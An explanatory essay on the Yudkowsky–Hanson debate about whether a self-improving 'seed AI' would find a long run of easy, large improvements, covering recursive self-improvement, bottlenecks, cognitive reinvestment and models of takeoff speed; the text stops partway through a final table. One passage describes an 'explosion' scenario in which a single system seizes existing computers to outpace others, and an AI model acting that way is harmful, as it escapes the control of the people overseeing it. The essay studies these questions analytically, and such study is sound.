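# Would a Self-Improving AI Find Many Easy, Large Improvements to Its Own Design?

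## The question and where it came from

A seed AI is a computer program that starts out less able than the people who wrote it and then repeatedly redesigns itself, becoming more able each time. In September 1998, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson disagreed about what such a program would do on the Extropians mailing list, an email forum for people interested in how technology might transform human life. Yudkowsky, who was then writing a long design document for a seed AI, expected it to pass quickly from roughly human ability to something far beyond. Hanson, an economist, asked why anyone should expect the program to find enough good improvements for that. Their disagreement is about how large the improvements are, how many exist, how hard they are to find, and who finds them.

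### The exchange

People on the list were discussing the singularity. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, used this term for the point at which technology produces minds greater than human ones and the future becomes hard to foresee. Max More, another contributor to the list, had no doubt that AI would eventually reach human level, but he doubted that drastically superhuman thinkers would follow at once.

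Yudkowsky (1998), in *Human AI to superhuman*, called this the best objection anyone had raised, and answered it on 7 September. He predicted that a seed AI would stall for a while below human level, probably at the stage where it had to understand its own architecture. It would then shoot past human level before halting, by which time it would be intelligent enough to develop powerful new technology quickly. He also argued that the limits of human intelligence were a poor guide to a mind that rewrites itself, because genes direct the wiring of the brain and people cannot rewire it by thinking about it.

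The next day, Hanson (1998) asked in *Re: Human AI to superhuman* where such conclusions could come from if not from other cases in which intelligence had grown. He used humanity as one such case. If being smart means knowing and being able to do a lot, as a six-year-old would define it, people are vastly smarter than their ancestors of a hundred thousand years ago. Hanson drew three observations from this history. First, smarter creatures can make any given improvement more easily, but people try the easiest and most rewarding improvements first, and these two effects offset each other. Second, growth is social, in that the whole world economy improves together. Third, easy large gains are very rare, so growth comes mainly from many small ones. He added that experience with writing AI programs taught similar lessons.

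He then asked why an isolated seed AI should find "a very long stream of easy big win improvements in its cognitive architecture", given that comparable processes had gone differently. He granted that an AI should be able to modify parts of its own design more easily than people can modify theirs, but noted that economic growth also consists partly of people slowly finding easier ways to change their society and themselves. This concedes less than it seems to, because a system that is easy to modify is not necessarily easy to improve. A programmer can change any line of a program in seconds, but most arbitrary changes break it.

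Yudkowsky (1998) replied within about an hour, in *Re: Human AI to superhuman*, that he was not reasoning by analogy. He said he had designed the program and was reporting how he thought it would work. He argued that nature contains no self-enhancing intelligences, so no past case could settle the matter. The two men thus disagreed about evidence as well as about AI. History may contain no comparable case, which weakens the argument from analogy. But a model of an unbuilt program is only as good as its author's assumptions, and Yudkowsky conceded that he was guessing where the program would first get stuck.

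### Four conditions in one phrase

Hanson's question contains four conditions. The gains must be easy and large, many of them must come in a row, and one system must find them on its own.

An improvement is easy if the system needs little search to find it and little work to put it in place. Hanson later separated these two kinds of work in a simple model, which Yudkowsky (1998) quoted in *Re: AI big wins*. In the model, the AI keeps a list of ideas for optimising itself and has to evaluate each idea as well as implement it. Ease matters because rising difficulty can cancel rising speed. If an early gain took ten trials and a later one takes ten thousand, a system that has become a hundred times faster takes ten times as long to reach the later gain.

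The size of each improvement determines how many the system has to find. Ten doublings make a system about a thousand times better. The same advance takes 73 steps at 10% each, or about 700 at 1% each.

The gains also have to keep coming, since a single large one would produce a better system but no further improvement. Yudkowsky pictured a ladder on which each rung lengthens the climber's arms. A climber who still can't reach the next rung is stuck until a human gives them a boost.

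The word "isolated" means that a single project gets far ahead of the others. If many laboratories, firms and AI systems make improvements and copy one another's, they might all advance very fast, but they advance together.

A compiler shows how a system can meet three of these conditions and still fail. Compilers translate the code that people write into instructions that a machine can run, and an optimising compiler also makes the translated program run faster. If a programmer writes an optimising compiler but has to translate it with a crude older one, the first working copy will be slow. The programmer then runs this slow copy on the compiler's own source code and gets a copy that runs twice as fast. The gain is easy (one command) and large (a doubling), and the compiler achieved it with its own methods. But running the fast copy on the same source code only produces the same fast copy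 again, because the compiler now works faster but still applies the same optimisations, so the gains end after one. Yudkowsky used this example, and concluded from it that the key steps for a seed AI would be changes to its fundamental architecture, with optimisation useful mainly for freeing computing power.

### Seed AI, bottlenecks and architecture

The underlying idea is older than the mailing list. Good (1965) reasoned in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people in all such activities could design even better machines. Recursive self-improvement is now the name for a process in which each improvement makes the system better at finding the next one.

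Good's argument begins with a machine that is already the best designer in the world. The seed AI that Yudkowsky (1999) described in *The Plan to Singularity* is initially "dumber than human" but can redesign itself, then use the intelligence it gains to do so again. It has to find its early improvements while it is still a poor designer, so easy gains matter most at this stage, when it is least able to search for them.

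Yudkowsky (1998), in *Singularity Analysis*, described the process with three quantities. Power is the computing hardware, efficiency is the amount of intelligence the program gets from a given amount of power, and intelligence is the result. A more intelligent program can do more to optimise its own code, which raises its efficiency. If the hardware is fixed, the outcome depends on how much new intelligence each gain brings. As a hypothetical example, if a gain of 10 points lets the program find 5 more, those 5 lead to another 2.5, and so on, the total approaches 20 points but never exceeds it. If every 10 points bring at least 10 more, the gains continue. Yudkowsky called the stage at which gains begin to sustain themselves the Transcend Point.

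A bottleneck is the opposite: extra intelligence yields almost no extra efficiency, and the system can find no further improvement without more hardware or human help. Yudkowsky allowed that a program might sometimes get through a bottleneck by searching for longer, but he doubted this would work if the cause lay deep in the architecture. He wrote in late September that a given version of the program would either reach its full potential within a few hours or bog down in a run that would take centuries. In both cases, its programmers would then adjust it and try again.

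Cognitive architecture is the basic design of a thinking system, meaning its parts, how they learn, and how they work together. It doesn't include what the system knows, the hardware it runs on, or its speed. Hanson used the phrase without defining it. The best guide to what Yudkowsky meant by it is his design document, *Coding a Transhuman AI* (Yudkowsky 1998), which he announced on the list the day before Hanson's question. Its table of contents includes modules for particular domains, a world-model that integrates them, symbols and memory, goals, and the ability to reason about oneself. In *Singularity Analysis*, he wrote that a program that doesn't understand architecture can only "optimize optimizers", like the compiler above, whereas one that does can write new abilities, or better AIs outright.

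The term "step sizes" refers to how a total gain divides among single improvements. A thousandfold advance might consist of ten doublings, hundreds of tiny gains, or one large leap and a long series of refinements. Neither man thought that improvements come in only one size. Yudkowsky (1998), in *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, described science as a structure of many small insights, some medium ones and a few large ones. Hanson had written that easy large gains were very rare, but not that they never occurred. They disagree about how much of the total comes from the few large steps, and about whether a system can reach the next large step without first taking many small ones.

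### What a present AI system could change

In 1998 it was natural to picture a self-improving program as one that edits its own source code. Yudkowsky defined seed AI that way in *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a published*, a Foresight Institute notice about a later version of his design. Present systems fit this picture less neatly, because most of their ability is in a neural network, a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers that no programmer writes. A system trying to improve itself could work on any of four things.

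A self-improving AI could change its trained weights, the adjustable numbers that hold what the network has learned. It could change the network's design, meaning the number of layers, how they connect and what each layer computes. It could change the training code, which feeds data to the network and adjusts the weights by a learning rule. Or it could change its scaffold, the ordinary code around a trained model that gives it tools, memory and a way of working.

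Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) prefer the word "harness" for the scaffold in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers. They include in it the standing instructions, tool definitions, memory stores, skill libraries and rules for when to stop. Because this code lies outside the model, the system can read and edit it like any other text, so they regard changes to it as the most concrete form of an AI agent rewriting itself.

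The four also differ in how hard it is to test a change, so an improvement that is easy to think of can still be slow to confirm. A system can edit its scaffold and try the new version straight away. A new network design or learning rule needs at least a trial training run to show whether it is better, and a full run is slow. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* includes an estimate that training each new generation of AI could take months.

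The network design and the learning rule in the training code come closest to what the 1998 writers meant by architecture, because together they determine what parts the system has and how those parts learn. The scaffold is a partial match, because in many present systems it supplies memory and coordinates separate modules, and Yudkowsky's design included both functions. The weights are closer to knowledge than to architecture, though the comparison is loose, because training also gives them abilities that a designer in 1998 might have expected to write by hand as separate modules.

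*Re: Seed AI milestones* (Yudkowsky, 2002) quotes a message in which Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, treated the human brain's kind of self-modification as a separate class, in which the low-level learning methods and the ways of representing knowledge stay fixed. A present system that edits its scaffold or trains its weights on its own output belongs in the same class.

Most of the current research on self-improvement does too. Chen and colleagues classify 393 of the papers they surveyed as being about systems that improve while in use, by revising their answers, adapting their weights or editing their scaffold. Another 340 deal with systems that produce data or feedback for training their own weights. Only 139 concern AI systems that carry out AI research, where a new network design or learning rule would most naturally appear. The survey is a sample, and Chen and colleagues warn that AI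 companies publish only part of what they do. Even so, the counts are a reason to be careful with any report that a system has "improved itself". A large gain from a better scaffold is real, but it is weak evidence that large gains in architecture are easy to find.

### Three answers

Yudkowsky replied to Hanson that large gains will follow one another, because a program that understands its own architecture can use each breakthrough to reach the next. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, maintained that large gains are rare and that progress depends on many small insights, which people accumulate slowly and share widely. The third answer is that most gains may well be small, but an AI could still far surpass human ability in a short time if it found and applied them fast enough.

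## The case for a long run of large gains

The case begins with the claim that human history is a poor guide to how a seed AI would develop. In Yudkowsky's account, evolution optimises people, while a seed AI optimises itself. He thought that even genetic engineering, in which people would alter the process that builds people, would follow a very different course from a seed AI's self-improvement.

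Hanson objected that cultures already enhance themselves, since adults can change what they teach the young. Yudkowsky replied that the feedback loop was incomplete. Evolution made people smarter, and smarter people produced more culture and larger populations, but their intelligence did not speed up evolution or make them smarter still. Fifteen years later, Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) restated the point in terms of investment. Gains from agriculture, science and computers have compounded, but people could never invest them in larger brains, faster neurons or better low-level neural algorithms. An AI could invest its gains in the equivalent of all three.

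This is a good reason to distrust a simple extrapolation from human history. It also suggests that the extrapolation would be too low, because a mind with an extra way to invest its gains should do at least as well as one without it. But it doesn't show how much the extra option helps, and the ability to install better algorithms adds little if they are very hard to find.

### From one gain to the next

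On 25 September 1998, Yudkowsky argued that a program can't apply the same optimisation trick over and over. He compared this to an old joke about compressing the whole of Usenet, an early network of discussion groups, down to one byte by repeated lossless compression. In his view, a small gain tends not to lead to further gains, because the next attempt would use much the same method. A large gain frees a lot of computing power, which the AI can use for a major redesign, such as dividing its work among its modules in a new way. The redesign makes the AI more intelligent and better at optimising, which helps it make the next large gain.

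Hanson's model of an AI working through a list of ideas, easiest first, seemed to count against a long run of large gains. Yudkowsky accepted that the ideas on any one list would get harder. But he argued, in a message he forwarded to the mailing list on 1 October, that each jump in intelligence lets the AI write a new list, and that if it can't, the jump was too small and the AI has reached a bottleneck. Hanson granted that an AI could add ideas and rank them again, but pointed out that many familiar growth processes do this too and have rarely grown faster than exponentially as a result.

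Yudkowsky and Hanson also counted improvements differently. Yudkowsky defined an increment as everything an AI can gain at a given level of hardware, optimisation and intelligence. If an AI reworks its code line by line and each line helps a little, he counted the whole rewrite as one large jump that happens slowly. In Hanson's model each successful idea brings a 10% improvement, so twenty successes make the AI almost seven times better, which Yudkowsky could count as a single increment.

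A record of many small improvements doesn't by itself refute Yudkowsky. He claims that an AI that has used up one set of ideas will often be able to think of another set that it could not have thought of before. But his definition of "large gains" is easier to meet than Hanson's phrase "easy big win" suggests, since a long and laborious rewrite would qualify.

### Jumps, stops and the human pace

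Yudkowsky used his ladder image to explain why an AI would either climb quickly or stop altogether. On each rung, the climber's arms lengthen quickly at first and then more and more slowly, so extra time barely helps. A climber who misses the next rung on the first try is unlikely to reach it on the second, and one who misses on the fourth is almost certain to miss on the sixteenth.

The analogy depends on how quickly the climber's arms stop growing. If they kept lengthening by even a small fixed amount each day, the climber would eventually reach every rung, and the climb would look slow and steady. Yudkowsky assumed that the benefits of a new level arrive in a burst and then die away. That may be right, but the ladder only illustrates this assumption and isn't evidence for it.

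Yudkowsky argued that human science, which faces the same kind of ladder, advances fairly steadily because a society has many competent researchers, a few creative ones and an occasional genius. A genius eventually comes along to break any bottleneck, but no breakthrough builds on itself for long, because geniuses run out of new insights and pass their prime. He then imagined a world in which every physicist had exactly the same ability. They would not discover Newtonian gravitation until all of them were as able as Newton, and they would stay at that level until all of them were as able as Einstein. He expected an AI to behave like this society because it would have a single level of intelligence, though he admitted that this need not be strictly true.

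The speed of a computer also has little to do with the speed of a brain. A jump could take an hour or several centuries, so Yudkowsky thought it would be "a remarkable coincidence" if it took just long enough to look like steady progress to people watching. He allowed that it might not be a coincidence if human programmers were unable to work on anything that happened much faster or slower than they do.

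That exception could cover a long stretch of the process. While people still choose the experiments, check the results and get the AI moving again when it stalls, their working speed limits the overall pace, which would explain steady progress without a coincidence. The coincidence argument applies fully only once the AI needs very little human help.

### Why architecture was the decisive bottleneck

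Yudkowsky expected the longest stall at architecture because a program that can only optimise, like the compiler, soon runs out of gains. On 23 September, he said the feedback would start once the AI had the ability that people use to design programs. He expected a sharp rise after that "even if there are no big wins", because feedback would steepen even a smooth curve.

He suggested that the rise might be large because the original design might be poor. Nobody knew how the brain's design worked, so the first seed AI might be a crude imitation that needed a hundred times the computing power of a human brain and was still less intelligent. If it then learned to use its hardware as efficiently as a brain does, it could match its old level of intelligence with 1% of its computing power and use the other 99% to become more intelligent.

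Yudkowsky also described the opposite case. If human programmers are more efficient designers than evolution, a seed AI might reach human-equivalent ability on a tenth of a brain's computing power. It would then have no spare hardware to exploit, and it might be no better than its makers at finding further efficiencies. He thought it could stay at the human level for years, at most ten, while available computing power doubled two or three times. He allowed that human intelligence might sit at a universal bottleneck, since all people operate at roughly the same level, and called the human level a reasonable guess for where AIs would halt.

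Yudkowsky's 1998 argument did not predict uninterrupted improvement. He expected "a long period" of adding computers and adjusting code before the decisive breakthrough. His hundredfold example shows how a large gain could arise, but in his tenfold example, which he also considered possible, improvement stalls for years.

### Folding the curve in on itself

Hanson and Yudkowsky took up the question again in 2008, in blog posts later reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). In *Recursive Self-Improvement*, published on 1 December that year, Yudkowsky argued that a process good at developing other processes should either flatline or "FOOM", his word for an explosive rise, when turned on itself. He thought progress at anything like a human pace was extremely unlikely.

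The next day, Yudkowsky (2008), in *Hard Takeoff*, explained the idea with a bond. An investor who holds a $100 bond at 5% and spends the interest receives $5 a year, or $250 over fifty years. If the investor buys more bonds with the interest instead, the holding grows to almost $1,150. Yudkowsky called the change from the first case to the second folding the curve in on itself. He thought human brains, working at a constant level of ability on a growing stock of knowledge, had already produced roughly exponential progress. In his view, an AI that used its discoveries to improve its own thinking would fold that curve in again.

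An AI's self-improvement would be gradual only if further improvements became harder at just the right rate to offset its growing ability. Yudkowsky compared this to flying through a keyhole. He added in the comments that human timescales are a narrow band, much as livable temperatures are rare in a universe that is mostly far hotter or far colder. An AI would probably improve either faster or slower than those timescales.

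Several readers objected. One argued that if Yudkowsky couldn't predict the course of growth numerically, he couldn't rule out a takeoff of six months. Yudkowsky answered that estimating the size of a target is a different problem from predicting exactly where something will land. Another objected that the AI starts out tied to the human timescale, since people will do all the early work of improving it, possibly for many years, and it will depend on the human economy for a time after that. This second objection is harder to answer, because AI progress begins at the speed of human research and has to move away from there, so its speed isn't a random draw from all possible speeds.

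*Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (Yudkowsky, 2008) gives a reason to expect gains to come in series, which is that one improvement can lead to another in a "cascade". Yudkowsky guessed that this had happened among human ancestors, where getting better at modelling other individuals led to better models of oneself, though he said that nobody could speak on the question with authority. A cascade differs from recursive self-improvement because one improvement can make another useful even when an outside process such as evolution has to find both.

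### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

By 2013 Yudkowsky had named the central quantity "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning what a system gains when it uses its thinking to become a better thinker. It might obtain more computing power, build faster computers or write better algorithms. These let it do more and better thinking, which it can use to improve itself again.

He illustrated the possibilities with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, which can split other atoms. The number k is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. Below 1, the reaction dies out. Above 1, it grows. Yudkowsky described three outcomes for AI in these terms:

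- **Fizzle (k below 1).** Large amounts of extra thinking bring small improvements. If a million units of work yield six units of improvement, as a base-10 logarithm would give, then adding those six units back to the million changes almost nothing.
- **Combustion (k slightly above 1).** AI speeds up the growth of the world economy, but no single system contributes more than a small share of the total. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, who had not confirmed that the description was fair.
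- **Explosion (k well above 1, with fast reinvestment).** One system improves its software, or gets hold of more existing computers, and becomes far more able without waiting for anyone to build new chip factories.

Yudkowsky's main evidence for an intelligence explosion was the evolution of human intelligence, in which he saw no sign that each improvement had taken ten times as long as the last. He also argued that human designers miss a great deal. In 2008 he compared a human programmer to someone without a visual cortex trying to paint, who can finish the picture only by working pixel by pixel. A commenter replied that acquired skill matters more than a dedicated sense, and that painting with a brush doesn't come naturally to people either. In the 2013 paper, Yudkowsky pointed out that people invent algorithms with brains that evolved largely to outwit other people, and that most of them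 can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads. He saw no reason why intelligence should suddenly become harder to improve just above the human level.

Computer chess shows that large gains can remain in software that experts have worked on for years. Yudkowsky's paper gives IBM's Deep Blue a rating of about 2,700 at 11.8 billion operations a second, and a later program, Deep Rybka 3, a rating of 3,202 at 2.4 billion. On the standard rating formula, a gap of 500 points gives the stronger player about 95% of the available points, though ratings from different pools of opponents are only roughly comparable. But human programmers found these improvements, and Yudkowsky noted that progress had been especially fast since people began publishing the source code of chess programs. The example therefore doesn't show that finding such gains takes a mind better than a human one.

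Timing is also a problem, because a seed AI starts out as a worse designer than its makers. If finding the improvements that people miss requires a better designer than people, those improvements can't help the AI until it has already surpassed human designers.

The 2013 paper put more weight on how quickly a system can reinvest than the 1998 messages did. Yudkowsky compared an investment that returns a hundredfold in a year with one that returns 0.1% in an hour. If the investor can keep reinvesting, the hourly gain compounds to roughly 6,300-fold over the year. He used the comparison to explain why an AI would rewrite its code before building chip factories. The better investment in his example is a long series of tiny gains, so his conclusion about speed doesn't depend entirely on large gains.

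### Does self-reference imply jumps?

Yudkowsky (1998) made the mathematical claim behind "jump or stop" in a September message, *Fwd: AI big wins*. Let y be the AI's ability and y′ the rate at which it improves. If the AI improves itself, this rate depends on its ability, so y′ = f(y) for some function f. He wrote that for any reasonable f, the solution curve is "either flat or sharp".

The simple family of equations y′ = yᵖ is enough to test this. Here y is ability, which starts at 1, and p measures how strongly present ability speeds up further improvement.

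| p | Ability after 1 unit of time | Ability after 10 units | Long-run behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no feedback) | 2 | 11 | Constant absolute gains |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 36 | Each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the last |
| 1 | 2.7 | 22,000 | Every doubling takes the same time |
| 1.1 | 2.9 | Infinite | Doublings come faster and faster, without limit |

The system improves itself in the last three rows, but it takes off without limit only when p is above 1. When p is between 0 and 1, growth continues forever, but each doubling takes longer than the one before. This wide range of cases falls between a jump and a stop. The keyhole from *Hard Takeoff* is narrow only if "gradual" means a constant doubling time, which requires p to be exactly 1.

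Even feedback of exactly 1 doesn't determine how fast ability grows. The bond equation is y′ = my, and a commenter on *Hard Takeoff* pointed out that m can take any value, with no line between fast and slow. Ability doubles about once a year if m is 0.7 a year, and about once a century if m is 0.007.

Hanson had made the general point in 1998, when he asked Yudkowsky why one shape of function was more realistic than another. Some shapes give growth slower than exponential, and others give faster growth that may still be very slow for a long time. Yudkowsky answered with the argument about repeated tricks and major redesigns, which is an empirical claim about AI programs and does not follow from the self-reference. By 2008 he seems to have accepted the mathematics. In a discussion under *Sustained Strong Recursion*, he included y′ = log y among his examples of recursion and said that growth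 wouldn't necessarily turn sharply upward if returns were sublinear.

The table does support him in one respect. The four systems look much alike after one unit of time but differ enormously after ten, and a difference of 0.1 in p separates steady doubling from a takeoff. Small differences in returns can therefore lead to extreme differences in outcome, and early progress is a poor way to tell the cases apart.

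The time it takes to go once around the feedback loop also matters. The philosopher Toby Ord calls this the generation time in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. He shows that even with larger gains in each round, growth can't become infinite within a finite time unless the generation time rapidly approaches zero.

Yudkowsky used the example of computer chips to argue that faster researchers should at least beat the old rate of progress. Suppose human researchers double the speed of computers every 18 months, and then begin to run on those computers themselves. The next doubling takes 18 months, the one after takes 9, then 4.5, and so on, so speed reaches infinity within 36 months. This happens only because each round takes half as long as the last. If every new chip still needed 18 months of factory construction, 36 months would bring two doublings. Yudkowsky didn't believe the infinite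 version as a forecast.

Fermi's reactor is a measured example of the same point. Its k was 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes. About 0.6% of the neutrons emerged late, from the further decay of fission products, and the reaction couldn't sustain itself without them. If the neutrons released immediately had given the same k on their own, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second, about 1,200 times as fast. AI self-improvement could likewise depend on slow steps, such as training a new model or testing a new design.

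### Would the run be long?

Even if Yudkowsky is right that an AI either improves in large jumps or stops improving, it could stop after the first jump. The claim that each gain "either sustains the process or doesn't" is true of any process, including one that fails early, so the case for a long run needs a separate reason to expect success at each level.

A long run of gains requires a very high chance of success at each level, because the chances multiply. If an AI has a 90% chance of getting from each level to the next, and the levels are independent, it has about a 35% chance of climbing ten levels and a 0.5% chance of climbing fifty. Yudkowsky would reject the assumption of independence, because he thought that an AI able to understand its own architecture had passed the hardest level and would find the later ones easier. The argument therefore depends heavily on his guess about where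 the main bottleneck is.

Self-improvement can also achieve a lot without sustaining itself. If each gain leads to another 90% as large, the total is ten times the first gain. At 99%, the total is a hundred times the first gain, which might look like a breakthrough even though the gains keep shrinking. Yudkowsky seems to have had such totals in mind when he wrote that the sum was presumably finite, and that he would call a small sum a bottleneck and a large one a breakthrough. Outcomes can fall anywhere between the two.

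His 2013 paper contains a better answer to the problem of early stops. Most self-improving programs may stall, and some might need centuries to get anywhere, but those programs don't matter much because people will keep starting new AI projects until one develops faster. An early stop is therefore rarely final for the field as a whole, even if it is final for a particular program. The weakness of this answer is that it relies on people for much of the improvement. If they have to restart the process after every stall, progress between stalls may be sudden, but progress over a decade depends on how quickly people find the next design.

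In 2021 Yudkowsky revised part of his view, remarking that deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data, had generalised earlier and faster than he had argued. This weakens his claim that broad ability depends on architecture, because people trained these networks without first building a program that understood its own design. But broad ability also came sooner than he had expected, so the result isn't evidence against large gains in general.

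A commenter on *Hard Takeoff* anticipated the difficulty in 2008. He expected a working AI's code to be fairly short and already well optimised by people, and most of its mind to consist of a vast number of learned connections that it would struggle to understand. In that case, the AI would gain little from tidying its source code. A better learning rule could still bring a very large gain, because it would improve everything the network learned afterwards.

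## The case for slow accumulation of small gains

Hanson first argued from human history that minds improve mainly through many small gains. Over the next twenty years, he added a theory of what intelligence consists of, but recent AI systems have made that theory harder to defend.

### Why growing skill might not speed things up

In 1998, Hanson observed that people try the easiest and most rewarding improvements first, which offsets their growing skill. Suppose each improvement makes a researcher 10% more productive, but the next one takes 10% more work to find. After fifty improvements, the researcher is more than a hundred times as productive, but the next one still takes as long to find as the first did. Ability then grows at a constant percentage rate, roughly as modern economies have.

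Nothing guarantees an exact balance. If each improvement takes 12% more work than the last, the wait between improvements grows to about two and a half times its original length after fifty steps. If each takes 8% more, the wait falls to 40% of its original length. Hanson expected a rough balance because he saw one in history, but an AI working through a new set of ideas could depart from it in either direction.

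Research on AI shows the rising difficulty he had in mind. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Noahpinion, 2026), economics writer Noah Smith describes an analysis by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas. They found that AI progress had sped up, but that each unit of progress cost more in research spending than the one before. They concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

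Hanson stressed that growth is social, but he noted that intelligence had risen dramatically even on tests designed to measure individuals apart from their social supports. This is some evidence against Yudkowsky's claim that human progress never made people themselves smarter, but it doesn't refute it, since better schooling could raise test scores without changing the design of the brain.

Hanson expected AIs to develop in a similar way. Something like genes would encode their structure, and the structures that spread most widely would shape later AIs. In his reply to Hanson, Yudkowsky objected that an AI that neither reproduces nor mutates at random isn't evolving in the technical sense. This objection is fair for a single program rewriting itself, but it matters less for a field in which many groups build AIs and copy the designs that work, which is closer to what Hanson had in mind.

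Hanson also observed that easy big wins are very rare. In a later post, which *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes, he explained the economy's fairly steady doubling time by the fact that single innovations are typically tiny compared to the world economy. But this comparison can hide large gains. An invention that doubles the output of an industry making up 0.1% of the economy adds only about 0.1% to the total. Steady overall growth is therefore compatible with big jumps in individual systems, such as a seed AI.

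### The one-page test

Yudkowsky described the history of AI as a few big wins among many failures. His examples were the speech-recognition program HEARSAY II, David Marr's theory of vision, neural nets, the analogy-making program Copycat, and Eurisko, a program that revised its own rules of thumb.

Hanson replied that if half a dozen insights made up most of AI's progress, someone could write them all on one short page, and anyone who understood the page would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else. This is plainly false, so he inferred that much of the skill lies in small insights that take years of reading and experience to accumulate.

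Yudkowsky more or less wrote the page in reply, with a line or two for each example. The insight behind HEARSAY II was to replace a hierarchy of procedures with many small ones that read and change shared data. The insight behind neural nets was to capture a pattern in many small trainable elements instead of programming it explicitly.

He also summarized the central idea of general relativity in two sentences, saying that gravity is a curvature of space-time rather than a force, and that an object in free fall follows a straight line through four dimensions. He said that this takes years to understand, but that the theory is one big, very complex insight rather than many small ones.

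The example shows that the test can't measure how much an insight contributes, because physicists need both the idea and the training to use it. Without the idea, even well-trained physicists would get the orbit of Mercury slightly wrong, and someone with the idea but no training couldn't use the two sentences to predict anything. So even if reading a page of ideas doesn't make someone an expert, the ideas may still have been a large part of the achievement.

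But Hanson's point about ease still holds. Einstein had the starting idea for general relativity in 1907 and published the finished equations in 1915, so this large gain took him eight years. Yudkowsky's own description of a few successes among many failures also suggests that big wins are hard to find.

AI systems might need to spend less time on training than people do. Every physicist has to learn the background from the beginning, but a program can pass everything it has learned to a copy of itself in the time it takes to copy a file, so AI systems would need to gain years of experience only once.

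Hanson also cited Doug Lenat, who wrote Eurisko. Lenat had concluded that researchers had already found most of the large gains, and that progress now depended on collecting a vast number of small pieces of knowledge. He started the Cyc project to collect them. Yudkowsky thought Lenat was wrong, and pointed out that Cyc had failed all its major goals.

In *Debating Yudkowsky*, a 2011 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson acknowledged that Cyc held a lot of knowledge but still didn't learn fast. He suggested that it might need more, or that Lenat might have chosen the wrong content or format. Either could be true, but a system's format for storing knowledge is close to what he and Yudkowsky meant by architecture. If the wrong format held Cyc back, then Cyc is evidence that architecture matters.

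### A mind made of many modules

Hanson wrote that post after he and Yudkowsky had debated the question in person at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. By then, he had narrowed the question to how "chunky" the undiscovered insights into thinking in general are, as opposed to insights into particular topics. He set aside the advantages of silicon and self-modifying code because every competing team would have them. He expected superintelligent machines eventually, but thought their abilities would come mainly from a vast stock of knowledge and computing power, and only a little from general architecture.

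One of his reasons came from research on innovation, which he summarised as finding that most value comes from many small innovations. Innovations useful across many kinds of tasks are rarer and usually need many small ones to support them. Intelligence covers nearly all mental tasks, so an innovation that improved it in general would need an extremely wide scope.

Hanson set out the underlying theory in a 2014 review on Overcoming Bias of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. He defined intelligence as average ability across many mental tasks. A brain does each task by combining modules, which are specialised parts refined by evolution, and computers combine software modules in much the same way. A system that does well across a wide range of tasks probably needs thousands of good modules. Making it much better in general means improving a great many of them, so "there's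 no one place to improve it".

If a task's running time is divided evenly among 100 modules, making one module instantaneous reduces the total time by 1%. To halve the total, a programmer has to double the speed of all 100 modules or make 50 of them instantaneous.

It is also hard to improve many modules at once. Hanson noted that software is often fragile and depends on its context, so much innovation consists of making new modules that resemble old ones but work in somewhat different settings. Programmers try to avoid this by writing more abstract code, but this is usually hard. He compared Bostrom's scenario to that of someone in the year 1000 who knows only that industry is coming and will involve iron and coal, and so imagines a blacksmith forging an industry by himself. Industry needed thousands of inventions and thousands of people.

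A reader of the review objected that the fastest changes often reorganise what already exists. Malcolm McLean's idea of treating the box, rather than the cargo inside it, as the unit of transport reorganised global trade, though he didn't invent ships, trucks or ports. Hanson could reply that container shipping needed new cranes, new ships and agreed box sizes before it paid off. But one design change made those smaller improvements worth pursuing.

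The module theory also has to explain why people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Yudkowsky took this correlation as a sign that powerful architectural insights remain to be found. Hanson answered that it would appear even if every module varied independently, because most tasks use many modules.

For example, suppose there are 100 equally important modules and each task uses 50 of them, chosen at random. Two tasks then share about 25 modules. If a person's score on a task is the sum of the qualities of the modules it uses, scores on the two tasks will have a correlation of about 0.5, even though no single feature makes some people better at everything.

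In 2011, however, Hanson had also suggested that the common factor might come from an overall resource in brain chemistry. If so, one adjustment would raise performance on nearly every task, though it wouldn't be an insight into architecture.

Hanson also drew on his nine years as an AI researcher, which ended in about 1994. In that time he never saw a choice of architecture make a huge difference relative to other reasonable choices. In most big systems, getting many details right mattered far more.

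This testimony is informed, but it concerns a period when no AI system had broad ability and computers were much slower than today's. Hanson wrote in the same review that good ideas usually have to wait until hardware is cheap enough to support them. A superior architecture might therefore have looked no better than its rivals on the computers he was using.

### How lumpy is progress?

Hanson returned to the question in *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), an interview with AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. He called progress "lumpy" if much of it comes in a few large pieces. In his view, people who expect large gains assume that intelligence is fundamentally simple. A typical part of intelligence matters a great deal if there are ten parts, but not if there are 100,000.

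He argued that most fields are of the second kind. In schools, companies and nations, most of the value lies in many specific tools, and relatively little in the most general ones. If each innovation improves one tool by some percentage, most innovations will add little, because most tools account for only a small share of the total value. His example was locomotives. A graph of the best locomotive at each date since about 1800 isn't perfectly smooth, but its biggest jumps make up a small part of the total change.

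Hanson's most concrete evidence was citations. The most cited papers receive a relatively small fraction of all citations, and he said this pattern is the same in every field, including mathematics. But citations measure attention, which is a poor guide to how much a discovery improved anything. The uniform pattern may reflect how academics cite each other more than how large their discoveries are. Hanson also acknowledged that lumpiness might vary between fields in a more fundamental sense.

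Hanson described the sizes of tools and innovations as following a power law, in which small ones are common and large ones increasingly rare. The share of the total gain that comes from large ones depends on how quickly they become rarer with size. In the simplest power law, the fraction of improvements larger than size x is proportional to x^(−α), so a higher α makes large improvements rarer. If α is above 1, the largest 1% of improvements supply 0.01^(1−1/α) of the total gain.

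| α | Share of the total gain from the largest 1% of improvements |
|---|---|
| 3 | 5% |
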